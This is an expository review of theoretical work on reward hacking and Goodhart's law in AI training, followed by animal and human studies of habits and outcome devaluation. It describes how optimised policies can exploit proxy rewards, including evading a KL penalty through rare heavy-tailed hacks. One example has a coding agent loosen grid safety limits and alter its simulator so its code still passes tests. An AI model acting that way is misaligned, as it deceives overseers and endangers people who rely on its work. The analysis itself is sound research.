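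### Proxies that no policy can exploit

The tutoring program from the first section can teach honestly, drill pupils on leaked questions, or sit idle. If idling counts as zero on both measures, the three policies score as follows:

| Policy | Understanding (goal) | Test score (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Teach | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Drill | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Moving from idling to teaching raises both scores, but moving from teaching to drilling raises one and lowers the other. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of rewards hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. In symbols, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each of the two rewards. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy can ignore a difference that matters to the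 goal, as long as it never reverses one.

Some simplified rewards pass this test. In one example, a person wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each room equally. If the robot's only choice is which set of rooms to clean, a reward that counts just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the uncounted room is never worth more than a counted one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

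Nearly all of these safe cases disappear once policies can be mixed at random. Suppose the school replaces the leaked questions, so that drilling now scores only 0.5. Both measures then rank teaching first, drilling second and idling last, and none of the three policies exploits the test. But the program could also toss a coin each term, teaching on heads and idling on tails. This averages 0.4 for understanding and 0.35 on the test. Drilling scores higher on the test than the coin-toss policy, even though it produces half as much understanding.

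The same reasoning works for almost any pair of rewards. Drilling produces as much understanding as a policy that teaches 25% of the time and idles otherwise, but its test score matches that of a policy that teaches 71% of the time. Any mixture between those figures therefore produces more understanding than drilling but scores lower on the test. This disagreement disappears only if drilling scores exactly 0.175, which makes the test score a constant multiple of understanding. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that randomise afresh at every step. Their result also covers many smaller sets of policies, such as all those within a fixed margin of the best. In each case, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies as the goal does or give them all the same score.

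The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a policy that can randomise freely in each situation. Language models only partly meet these assumptions. They give every possible next word some probability, but they use the same parameters in all situations, so they cannot adjust their behaviour in each one separately. If developers choose only from a finite list of policies, such as ten saved versions of a model, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the goal. Finding this proxy may require knowing how the goal ranks those policies.

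A more serious limitation is that the definition counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because a policy that solved climate change and left the plates dirty would score badly despite doing more good. Nobody expects training to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that designers can almost never guarantee that a proxy is unhackable, but they stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

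### Why the true score turns down

Training on an imperfect proxy often improves performance on the intended goal for a while and then makes it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions given less weight. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a flat-walled region of this space, partly because no frequency can be negative.

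Suppose the tutoring program faces the original test, on which drilling scores 0.9, and starts by dividing its time equally between teaching, drilling and idling. Its pupils have an average understanding of 0.33 and an average score of 0.53. The most direct way to raise the score is to idle less and to teach and drill more, with drilling increasing faster. Understanding also rises, reaching 0.46 when no idle time is left. The program then teaches 44% of the time and drills 56%, and can raise the score further only by replacing teaching with drilling. If training continues, it ends up drilling all the time, with a score of 0.9 and an understanding of 0.2, below the initial 0.33.

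In this example the directions of the proxy and the goal are 58° apart. Whenever the angle is below 90° and training starts away from the walls, the goal improves at first. The path bends each time it meets a wall, and the goal may start to fall at any bend. After each bend, the same amount of change in behaviour raises the proxy by less.

Designers can use that slowing to decide when to stop training if they know that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most some value θ. Training cannot harm the goal as long as the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour stays above sin θ times what it would be without walls. With θ = 58°, the threshold is 85%. The tutoring program's gain drops to 21% at the wall, so a designer following the rule would stop training there, with understanding at its peak of 0.46. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10° would set the threshold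 at 17% and train the program into pure drilling. Even with the right angle, the rule leaves understanding well below the 0.8 that teaching alone would produce.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the account on small simulated worlds, with randomly drawn goals and proxies at various distances from them. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. This is because it stops optimisation as soon as performance could fall on any goal within the angle θ of the proxy, even if performance on the real goal would have kept improving.

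The 19.3% figure describes random rewards in small worlds, but designers do not choose their proxies at random. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list the frequency of every possible action in every possible conversation. Designers would have to estimate those frequencies from samples, and θ from cases where someone can judge the goal directly.

### Light and heavy tails

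Whether selecting high-scoring outputs still serves the goal, despite a reward model's scattered errors, depends largely on how common very large errors are.

Let G be the true score of an answer, E the error, and G + E the proxy. Suppose G and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they have the same spread, each contributes half of the proxy score on average, so the expected G is half the proxy. The best of 1,000 answers by proxy has a proxy score near 4.6 and a G near 2.3, whereas choosing by G directly would have given a G of about 3.2. The error reduces the gain from selection, but selecting from more answers still helps, and the best of a million by proxy has an expected G of about 3.4. Larger independent, normally distributed errors slow the gain without stopping it. If the errors are three times as spread out, the best of 1,000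 by proxy still has a G of about 1.

Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. The best of 1,000 answers typically has a proxy score of about 40 and an expected G of only 0.08. The best of a million typically has a proxy score above 1,000 but an expected G of about 0.003, so stronger selection has made the chosen answer worse.

The two cases differ in how a high proxy score usually arises. With two normal scores, a proxy of 10 most often comes from a G of about 5 and an error of about 5, because either one reaching 10 alone is far rarer than both reaching 5. With the second kind of error, one answer in a hundred has an error above 10, while only about three in ten million have a G above 5, so a high proxy score is almost always due to error.

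A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for a process that accepts only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, assuming the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, then as the threshold rises, the expected goal value of accepted answers approaches the average for all answers before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit.

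### Why a KL penalty may not help

When companies train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the probability of an output under the trained policy and Q is its probability under the starting policy. They hope the reward model will make only small errors on outputs like those it learned from.

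The penalty works well in the example with two normally distributed scores. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy has an average proxy score of 2 and an average G of 1, and halving the weight doubles both averages.

With the heavy-tailed error, a policy can earn a very large proxy reward for almost no penalty. About one answer in 100 million from the starting policy has a proxy score above 10,000. If a new policy produces such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by about 20, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. If the proxy were the sum of two normal scores, that much divergence could raise its average by at most 0.2. The average G barely changes, because the rare answers are exceptional only in their error. A policy that instead favours answers scoring above a million can get the same gain with a divergence of about 0.00015,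 so raising the penalty weight does not solve the problem.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the starting policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed. The proof applies to language models because they build an answer one piece of text at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. It does not show that training finds these policies, since ordinary training would have to produce a one-in-100-million answer before it could reinforce that answer. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Their argument is more worrying for developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed level, because a policy under that constraint can raise its proxy score by making its rare hacks more extreme and offset the extra divergence by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

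Heavy-tailed errors may be rare in current reward models. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score random token strings and text written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) likewise reports that optimising against reward models resembles selection among normally distributed variables. But the evidence on tails is indirect, because Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy scores rather than the errors, and a search can cover only a tiny share of possible texts.

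Independence is the less realistic assumption. A reward model that overrates confident answers, for example, makes larger errors on some kinds of answer than on others. Kwa and colleagues describe a normally distributed goal and an error that is nonzero only when the goal lies between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of the goal. But almost all the extreme proxy scores come from answers in that middle range, so under strong selection the expected goal gets no higher than 1. They suggest that some kind of dependence between error and goal explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true scores fall in their experiments on reward models, even though the open reward models appear to have light tails.

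Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the capped reward can differ from the intended goal. If a trading program's penalty for losses is capped, for instance, a ruinous loss counts no more than a large one.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too strict a standard and start from how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer who controls a few self-driving cars in traffic might reward average speed, because in ordinary driving higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The paper represents the familiar behaviour the designer has in mind as a reference policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward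 than the reference policy does.

Whether a behaviour counts as hacking then depends on the reference policy. If the tutoring program starts by dividing its time equally and ends by drilling all the time, understanding falls from 0.33 to 0.2, which counts as hacking. If it starts by idling, understanding rises from 0 to 0.2, so the same final behaviour does not count. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the test is hackable in both cases because it ranks drilling above teaching.

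The correlation also sets a limit on how badly optimisation can go. Suppose both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives this bound for a new policy with average proxy reward P:

gain in true reward ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average squared proportional change in how often the policy takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reference policy's frequencies. The first term is the part of the goal the proxy tracks, and the second is the most the new policy could lose on the part the proxy misses.

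With a correlation of 0.8 and P = 1, the smallest possible χ² is 1, and the true reward rises by at least 0.8. If the policy gets the same proxy reward with a χ² of 2, the guaranteed gain is only 0.2. At a χ² of 5, the bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. A well-correlated proxy is therefore safe to optimise up to a point, which depends on how much unnecessary change in behaviour comes with the higher score.

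Penalising χ² also discourages the strategy that defeats the KL penalty. The policy that raised the probability of certain answers from one in 100 million to one in a thousand had a KL divergence of about 0.01, but its χ² is about 100. The bound does not apply to that example, because the error has infinite variance and the correlation is undefined. Laidlaw and colleagues applied their penalty to the situations the policy encounters as well as its actions, since a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. They found that penalties of this type improved the true reward in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in language model training.

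These assumptions are easier to check than those about tails, because designers can estimate r by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. But the estimate applies only to that behaviour, and the bound is for the worst goal consistent with the estimate. A negative bound therefore no longer guarantees an improvement in the true reward, though the true reward may still be rising.

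### When there are too many outcomes to specify

A policy that does worse than the reference policy may do only slightly worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimising a proxy would lead to disaster. It calls a result catastrophic if its true value falls below a threshold set between those of two cases. In the first, a robot controlled by an untrained network, with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, falls over and does little harm. In the second, a superintelligent robot uses its detailed knowledge of the world to rearrange it to suit a randomly chosen reward.

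In one example, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers could forbid either trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every trick in advance.

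The theorem makes several strong assumptions. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores highest on the proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it in advance. What the agent can achieve is unrelated to what the designer wants, and knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Under these conditions, the proxy can avoid catastrophe only if it contains at least d/p bits of information about the designer's wishes.

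Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The quantity d is larger when acceptable outcomes are rarer. Dividing by p accounts for the need for contingency plans, since the agent may be unable to reach an acceptable outcome that the designer has described precisely. If the agent can reach only one outcome in a million, the designer must describe roughly a million acceptable ones to be confident that the agent can reach one of them.

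The size of the requirement depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose values run up to 1, the catastrophe threshold is 0.5 and the baseline for a random reward is 0.001. Then d is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less than a modern reward model can store. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they treat an outcome as a record of everything the software will encounter, which might take terabytes to describe, and assume that the plan must cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

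The assumption that outcomes have unrelated values is also unrealistic. A designer who says a blackout in March is bad has also revealed something about a blackout in April. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes of equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. The paper argues that p would still be tiny, but this assumes that outcomes in the same group are either all reachable or all unreachable. If the groups were broad, such as "the grid runs safely all year", a capable agent could reach an acceptable one in almost any environment. With p near 1, the requirement in the example above falls to about 4 bits. The theorem would then give little reason to think the proxy dangerous, though this would not prove it safe.

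The same paper proves a more hopeful result for less capable agents. However little information a designer can provide, optimising some proxy by a limited amount does better than acting in ignorance, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. The proof uses a KL penalty and assumes a finite set of outcomes, so it does not cover true heavy tails. It also does not establish how much optimisation is right.

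The theorems also describe an agent that is actively maximising a fixed proxy, whereas companies typically train a model for a limited time and then release it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model would behave as if it were still maximising the proxy. The answer depends on what the model learned to pursue, which the arguments about motives did not settle either.

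### How often failure should be expected

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from this kind of mathematics, that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. They argue that designers cannot express their intentions exactly, that training never perfectly satisfies even the written objective, and that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful.

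The first two claims are hard to dispute. The third is too strong as a general rule, because a designer with a reliable upper limit on θ can use the stopping rule, and one who knows r can calculate how much change is safe. But both are hard to estimate for large models, so the claim may hold in practice for the systems that concern Maier and colleagues most. They also think severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The theorems do not establish this, because they show which failures are possible under certain assumptions, not how often real systems meet them.

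Estimating a failure rate would require knowing which proxies designers use, which policies training reaches, and how much worse those policies are for the goal. In 2022 Skalse and colleagues wrote that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. That record is only weak evidence about what happens under stronger optimisation. The tutoring program's pupils understood more as their scores rose until the program ran out of idle time, so a designer who checked before then would have found that the scores tracked understanding.

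## Experiments on habits and lasting values in animals and people

The theorems on imperfect proxies describe a learner whose reward stays the same while training raises its score. For animals and people, an outcome can also lose its value after they have learned an action to get it. A rat that keeps performing the action may still want the outcome, or its surroundings may trigger the action whether it wants the outcome or not. Psychologists have been trying to separate these two explanations since the early 1980s, with more success in rats than in people.

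### The outcome devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson devised outcome devaluation, the test from the first section. In the early version that Smith and Graybiel describe, a rat learns to press a lever for food. A drug then makes the rat ill away from the lever, and the rat comes to dislike the food. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food.

The test is informative because of the order of its stages. The rat has never pressed the lever and then eaten food it dislikes. If it presses less at the end, it must have combined two pieces of knowledge, that pressing brings this food and that the food is now unpleasant. A rat that keeps pressing either hasn't combined them or isn't using the result.

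Adams found that moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after the food had lost its value, while rats trained long after they had mastered the task kept working for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that other researchers have since produced the same effect with a gentler devaluation. They let the rat eat its fill of one food shortly before the test and check whether it works less for that food than for one it still wants.

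Neither of the pure methods of choice from the first section explains the behavior of both of Adams's groups. An agent that relies on stored value should keep pressing whether it has made ten rewarded presses or ten thousand, and a planning agent should stop in both cases. The way the rat chooses must therefore change with training.

### How repetition could produce a habit

Most researchers explain the change with two brain systems that compete to control action. A goal-directed system predicts what an action will bring and evaluates whether the animal wants it. A habit system links the action to the surroundings where the animal usually performs it. Repetition strengthens this link until the sight of the lever alone can trigger a press.

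Smith and Graybiel report that rats can also form habits without extended training if food becomes available only after a varying length of time. Suppose the wait averages 30 seconds, after which the next lever press delivers a pellet. A rat that presses every three seconds gets a pellet about every 31.5 seconds. Pressing twice as fast shortens that to about 30.75 seconds, which gives the rat only about 2% more food. If pellets instead came after a certain number of presses, pressing twice as fast would double the food. On the timed schedule, the rat has little evidence that its pressing controls how much it eats, which may be why its behaviour comes to depend less on the food.

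Another possibility is that repetition strengthens an action directly, whatever the action brings. Let H be the strength of the link between a context and an action, and suppose that each time the animal performs the action there, the link changes by

H ← H + α(1 − H)

With α = 0.005, H reaches 0.39 after a hundred presses and 0.99 after a thousand. The error term compares what the animal did with what it usually does in that place, and does not include reward. Reward matters because it gets the animal to press often enough for the link to form. Such a signal would be value-free, since it would strengthen a repeated action without recording what the action was worth. It would also explain why extra training can entrench an action long after a stored value has levelled off, which the prediction-error rule can't.

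An overtrained rat would keep pressing in a short test whether its habit came from a stored value or from repetition alone, so the devaluation experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations. A long test without food could distinguish them, because each unrewarded press lowers a stored value but would strengthen a link that depends only on repetition. A rat governed entirely by such a link would never stop, so if a rat stops pressing once the food stops, something else must also influence its behaviour.

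The shift towards habit may not need two competing systems. Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, simulated an animal that always plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the value of everything beyond. It learns quickly where each action leads, but the long-run estimate takes many sessions to form, so planning dominates its choices early in training. Later the long-run estimate counts for more, and it does not change when the outcome's value does. When Okitsu and Sakai changed the food's value from 1 to −1 after one to forty sessions, pressing fell less after longer training, with the simulation's settings unchanged. This shows that one system could produce Adams's pattern, but not that a rat's brain works this way.

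### Extensively trained animals that stayed sensitive

Long training does not reliably make animals insensitive to a drop in a reward's value. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food. After training the rats extensively, the experimenters paired one of the foods with a toxin. When tested without food, the rats cut back specifically on the action that had earned that food. To do this, they must have remembered which action earned which food.

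The rats often did not stop completely, and some researchers took the remaining responses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath doubt this. A rat may press a few more times to check whether the lever still works, and animals commonly respond more for a while after a reward disappears. The devaluation may also have been incomplete, because a rat has to approach the food dispenser to eat the poisoned food and may start refusing to go there before it fully dislikes the food.

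Eder and Dignath conclude that habits form more readily when training is long, when the animal has only one action to learn, and when rewards depend on elapsed time. Even under these conditions, animals in some experiments still respond to the value of the outcome. Adams showed that extended training can make animals insensitive to that value, but the number of repetitions alone is a poor guide to whether it has.

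### Values that last for months

A devaluation test usually follows soon after the outcome loses its value. The neuroscientist Okihide Hikosaka and his colleagues have investigated how long a learned value lasts when the reward stops. *Distinct basal ganglia circuits controlling behaviors guided by flexible and stable values* (Kim and Hikosaka, 2013) describes the problem they started from. An animal needs to keep track of both objects that keep their value for years and objects whose value changes from day to day.

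*Separate groups of dopamine neurons innervate caudate head and tail* (Kim, Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka, 2014) describes training three monkeys to look at abstract images on a screen. In each set of eight images, four always brought a drink and four never did. Each image appeared twenty times in a daily session, and the researchers tested only images that the monkey had practised in more than four sessions. The three monkeys learned the values of 272, 456 and 608 images. A separate task used two other images, only one of which brought a drink, and the two swapped values every thirty to forty trials.

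The researchers recorded from the caudate nucleus, a long structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Neurons in its head responded according to which image had recently brought a reward, and their responses reversed when the values did. Neurons in its tail were unaffected by these short-term reversals but responded differently to images that had consistently brought a reward and images that never had. *Robust Representation of Stable Object Values in the Oculomotor Basal Ganglia* (Yasuda, Yamamoto and Hikosaka, 2012) found that neurons further along the pathway also responded to stable values rather than recent ones. Both kinds of information reach the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes, but *Basal ganglia circuits for reward value-guided behavior* (Hikosaka, Kim and colleagues, 2014) concludes that they take different routes to it.

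To test what remained without reward, the group let monkeys look freely at several familiar images at once and gave them no drink, wherever they looked. The monkeys still looked more at the images that used to bring a drink. Kim (2021) reports in *Brain substrates for automatic retrieval of value memory* that both monkeys and people kept this bias for more than a month after training, and that some recordings showed neurons still responding differently to these images than to the others more than a year later.

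In *Primate ventral striatum maintains neural representations*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave 26 people five days of similar training with images that earned them 100 Korean won, lost them 100 won or did neither. On the fifth day, before training, the participants viewed arrays of nine images for eight seconds with nothing at stake, and they looked longer at the rewarded images than at the others. When they chose freely between images without feedback, they kept choosing the rewarded ones throughout the session.

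People had seen the winning images more often during training because they kept choosing them. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which participants saw some new images more often than others, without any reward. These participants developed no bias in where they looked or what they chose, so familiarity alone does not create the preference, at least for gaze. This is some evidence against a purely value-free explanation, although being shown an image repeatedly is not quite the same as repeatedly choosing it.

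There is also causal evidence that the caudate tail drives the bias. Kim reports that silencing the tail with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, impaired the monkeys' automatic tendency to look at good images. In *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail*, Amita, Kim and colleagues (2020) used light to activate the pathway leading out of the tail, which made it easier for monkeys to shift their gaze. The stored values therefore seem to direct the eyes as well as record what the animal has learned.

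A slow learning rate could explain much of this persistence. In the recording sessions, a monkey saw each image at least six times, and the drinks it received did not depend on which image was showing. Under the prediction-error rule, the gap in learned value between a good image and a bad one should shrink by a fraction α each time the monkey sees both. Six viewings would remove nearly half the gap if α = 0.1, but only 6% if α = 0.01. At the lower rate, the monkey would need a hundred rewarded viewings to learn 63% of a new image's value. The lower rate fits the tail, which learns slowly and retains what it learns. The head needs a much higher rate to follow values that reverse every few dozen trials. The rule predicts no loss at any learning rate during the months when a monkey did not see the images.

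The two regions may also receive different teaching signals. Kim and colleagues injected tracers into the head and the tail in two monkeys and found that largely separate groups of dopamine neurons supply the two regions. Anatomy cannot show what those neurons signal, but Kim cites recordings in which dopamine neurons in the area that supplies the tail responded differently to good and bad images. The signal that reaches the tail therefore probably carries information about value as well as repetition.

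The gaze bias is strong evidence that a learned preference can persist without reward, but it does not show that the preference is insensitive to outcomes. Each image kept the same value throughout training, and the monkey lost nothing by looking at a formerly good image in the free test. To test for insensitivity, researchers would have to pair one of the long-rewarded images with something unpleasant and then check whether the monkey still looked at it.

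### Training people for three days

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported what looked like the human version of Adams's result. Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, each signalled by a different abstract image. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it and went back to the keys, which now earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

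For almost a decade, Tricomi's experiment was the only published one in which extra training had produced a habit in people. De Wit and colleagues then reported five failed attempts to do the same, made between 2011 and 2016. Two closely repeated Tricomi's task. In a third, participants had to avoid responding for outcomes they had learned were no longer worth anything.

In the other two, people learned to avoid something unpleasant. For example, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal within three-quarters of a second to prevent an electric shock to one wrist. A short-training group practised with each warning signal twice and a long-training group 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and watched whether the students still pressed the pedal that had protected it. The long-training group was no more likely to do so. This is a mild test, because 33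 presses in a single session is far less practice than most everyday habits get, but the three-day versions of Tricomi's task also failed to show an effect of more practice.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two further attempts. Pool and colleagues ran Tricomi's task at several laboratories and registered their analysis in advance. Gera and colleagues repeated the task inside a scanner, in case the stress of being scanned had contributed to the original result. In both studies, people who had trained for three days reduced their pressing for the devalued snack about as much as people who had trained for one.

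Four research teams have looked for the training effect in this task or a close variant since Tricomi's experiment, and none has found it. The original experiment had only 16 people in one group and 15 in the other, and small samples can greatly exaggerate an effect. The simplest conclusion is that three days of pressing keys for snacks does not make people more habitual than one day does. It is still unclear whether people were habitual after both amounts of training or after neither.

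### Habits within a day

Pool and colleagues favoured the first possibility. When they sorted participants by how much each had changed after the devaluation, most people in both groups had hardly changed. The average drop in pressing came from a minority who adjusted strongly. Gera and colleagues found the same pattern. Both teams suggested that one day of the task is enough to form habits in most people, so training for three days would have little further effect.

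The animal experiments give the idea some support. In the version of the task that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues adapted from Pool and colleagues' code, a reward becomes available at unpredictable times, ten seconds apart on average. Rats can form habits on this type of schedule without long training. Pool and colleagues also found that people with more anxiety and worry were more likely to keep pressing, as one might expect if stress weakens deliberate control.

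Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raise two objections to this reading. If habits grow with repetition, a habit formed in one day should be weaker than one formed in three, and a good test should detect the difference. A brain that turned every action into a rigid habit within an hour would also be badly suited to a changing world. These expectations are reasonable, but they come from the theory of habits that is in question. The more useful objection is the practical one that the snacks may not really have lost their value.

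Participants in Tricomi's experiment received the snacks they had earned when the session was over, so it made sense to keep earning snacks they would want again the next day. Some participants may have stopped eating before they were full because they felt embarrassed or wanted to finish. Others may have pressed keys because there was nothing else to do. In each case the experimenter would record a habit even though the person was acting for a reason.

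### Replacing snacks with money

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the value of a reward. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to collect pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount of real money. One group of 55 trained on a single day, and another group of 52 trained six times as much over three days. Participants then read that a crisis had arrived and that collecting gold would now reduce their earnings. They rated how pleasant they found each outcome, then pressed the keys again in a test in which no rewards appeared.

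Both groups pressed far less for gold, and the experimenters found no significant difference in how selectively the groups cut back. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of a training effect by only about 1.6 to 1. But the trend was the opposite of what the habit account predicts. When the researchers sorted participants as Pool and colleagues had done, 77% of the three-day group fell into the more sensitive cluster, compared with 56% of the one-day group. The researchers suggest that people who had practised longer understood the task better and found the announcement less confusing.

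Even in the less sensitive cluster, most of the 36 people pressed less for gold than for diamonds. The cluster's average adjustment was about as large as that of the *sensitive* clusters in the earlier snack experiments. Participants who still rated gold as fairly pleasant after the announcement tended to change their pressing less, which suggests some of them had misunderstood the announcement.

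The researchers then reanalysed the data from the snack experiments. People whose liking for the devalued snack fell more, relative to the other snack, also tended to reduce their pressing for it more. Changes in hunger did not correlate with the drop in pressing. The correlations with liking were 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data, 0.28 in Gera and colleagues' and 0.32 in the new experiment, which means that liking accounted for between 4% and 10% of the variation in rank order. Incomplete devaluation therefore accounts directly for only a small part of the differences between people, though a single pleasantness rating is a crude measure and would understate a stronger relationship. An inattentive participant might also rate the snacks carelessly and fail to adjust their pressing, without wanting the snack at all.

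The sorting method can also misclassify people who press slowly. It scores people by how much further their pressing fell for the devalued outcome than for the other one. Someone who pressed twice a second for each and then stopped pressing for gold gets a score of 2. Someone who pressed once every ten seconds for each and then stopped pressing for gold gets a score of 0.1, which looks like almost no change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in their data whom the method had classified as insensitive even though they never pressed for gold in the test.

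Using money instead of snacks may also have encouraged deliberate control, because a written announcement prompts people to think about what they are doing and a full stomach does not. The experiment cannot rule this out. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison group with snacks would have helped, but point out that experiments that do find stronger habits after longer training also use explicit instructions.

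Other experiments support the view that strong devaluation has effects that weak devaluation does not. In an experiment described by Eder and Dignath, people learned which symbols went with red and yellow lemonade, and separately which keys earned each. Seeing the symbol for a lemonade then made them press its key more. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, and in rats it can persist even after experimenters poison the food. The experimenters made one lemonade taste bad. When participants had to drink what they earned straight after each round, the symbol for the bad-tasting lemonade stopped increasing their pressing. When they could take it away in bottles, the symbol's effect disappeared in the first round but returned in the second.

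A similar dispute concerns stress. Schwabe and Wolf found that stressed people were more likely to keep responding for a food they had eaten their fill of. Buabang and colleagues ran a comparable experiment but made the food taste bad, and both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. On balance, incomplete devaluation explains the persistent key pressing better than habits that reach full strength in a day. These results don't rule out habits, though, because people in these tasks had plenty of time to overrule them.

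### Forced fast responses

If a habit is an automatic response that people can suppress, it should appear when they have no time to suppress it. Several experiments use this logic. Suppose, for illustration, that the practised response to a signal is ready after 0.3 seconds, but the response that suits the person's present aim takes 0.6 seconds to work out. Someone who has to answer at 0.4 seconds will show the habit, which would stay hidden if they had a full second to answer.

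Hardwick and colleagues taught people four pairings of a signal and a response, either in one session or over four consecutive days, and then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People who had practised for four days gave the old response by mistake more often than those who had practised for one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare. Martínez-López and colleagues likewise found that people with more training needed longer to produce a new correct response. These experiments detect an effect that grows with practice, which Tricomi's task fails to do.

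In Hardwick's experiment, however, the correct response to a signal changed, but the value of the outcome did not. The errors show that the old link between signal and response survived, which is evidence that the action persisted. Luque and colleagues came closer to a devaluation test. Their participants were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value than when it had kept it. The delay grew with training and appeared only under time pressure. The participants still acted according to the outcome's new value, but needed more time to do so.

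The kind of response may matter as well as the time available. Du and Haith found that choosing and preparing a movement becomes habitual more easily than starting one. In Tricomi's task, people only have to refrain from pressing a key, whereas Hardwick's participants had to replace one movement with another. The snack experiments may therefore have tested for habits in starting a movement, the part of an action least likely to become habitual.

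### What persists when an action persists

Both sides of the dispute over the human experiments agree that many people kept pressing for a snack just after eating their fill of it, but they disagree about whether these people still wanted it. The test without reward cannot settle that, so an experimenter has to check separately whether each participant still wants the outcome.

Researchers can study the basis of habits more directly in rats. Smith and Graybiel describe experiments that disabled either the outer part of the upper striatum or the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Rats that would otherwise have ignored a devaluation then acted according to the food's current value. A permanent injury might have prevented the habit from forming, but temporarily silencing the infralimbic cortex also made rats act on the food's current value. This implies that the habitual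 rats had learned to dislike the food and still knew which action earned it, even though they kept pressing. The forced-response experiments suggest that people are similar, since the same person can give the old response when hurried and the right one when not.

Smith and Graybiel's recordings from the striatum of rats running a maze for food also support their warning that a faded habit can return quickly. As the rats practised the run, bursts of activity developed at its beginning and end. When the experimenters removed or greatly reduced the food, this pattern faded and the activity began to resemble that of untrained animals. When they restored the food, the pattern returned almost fully formed, without the long training that had first produced it.

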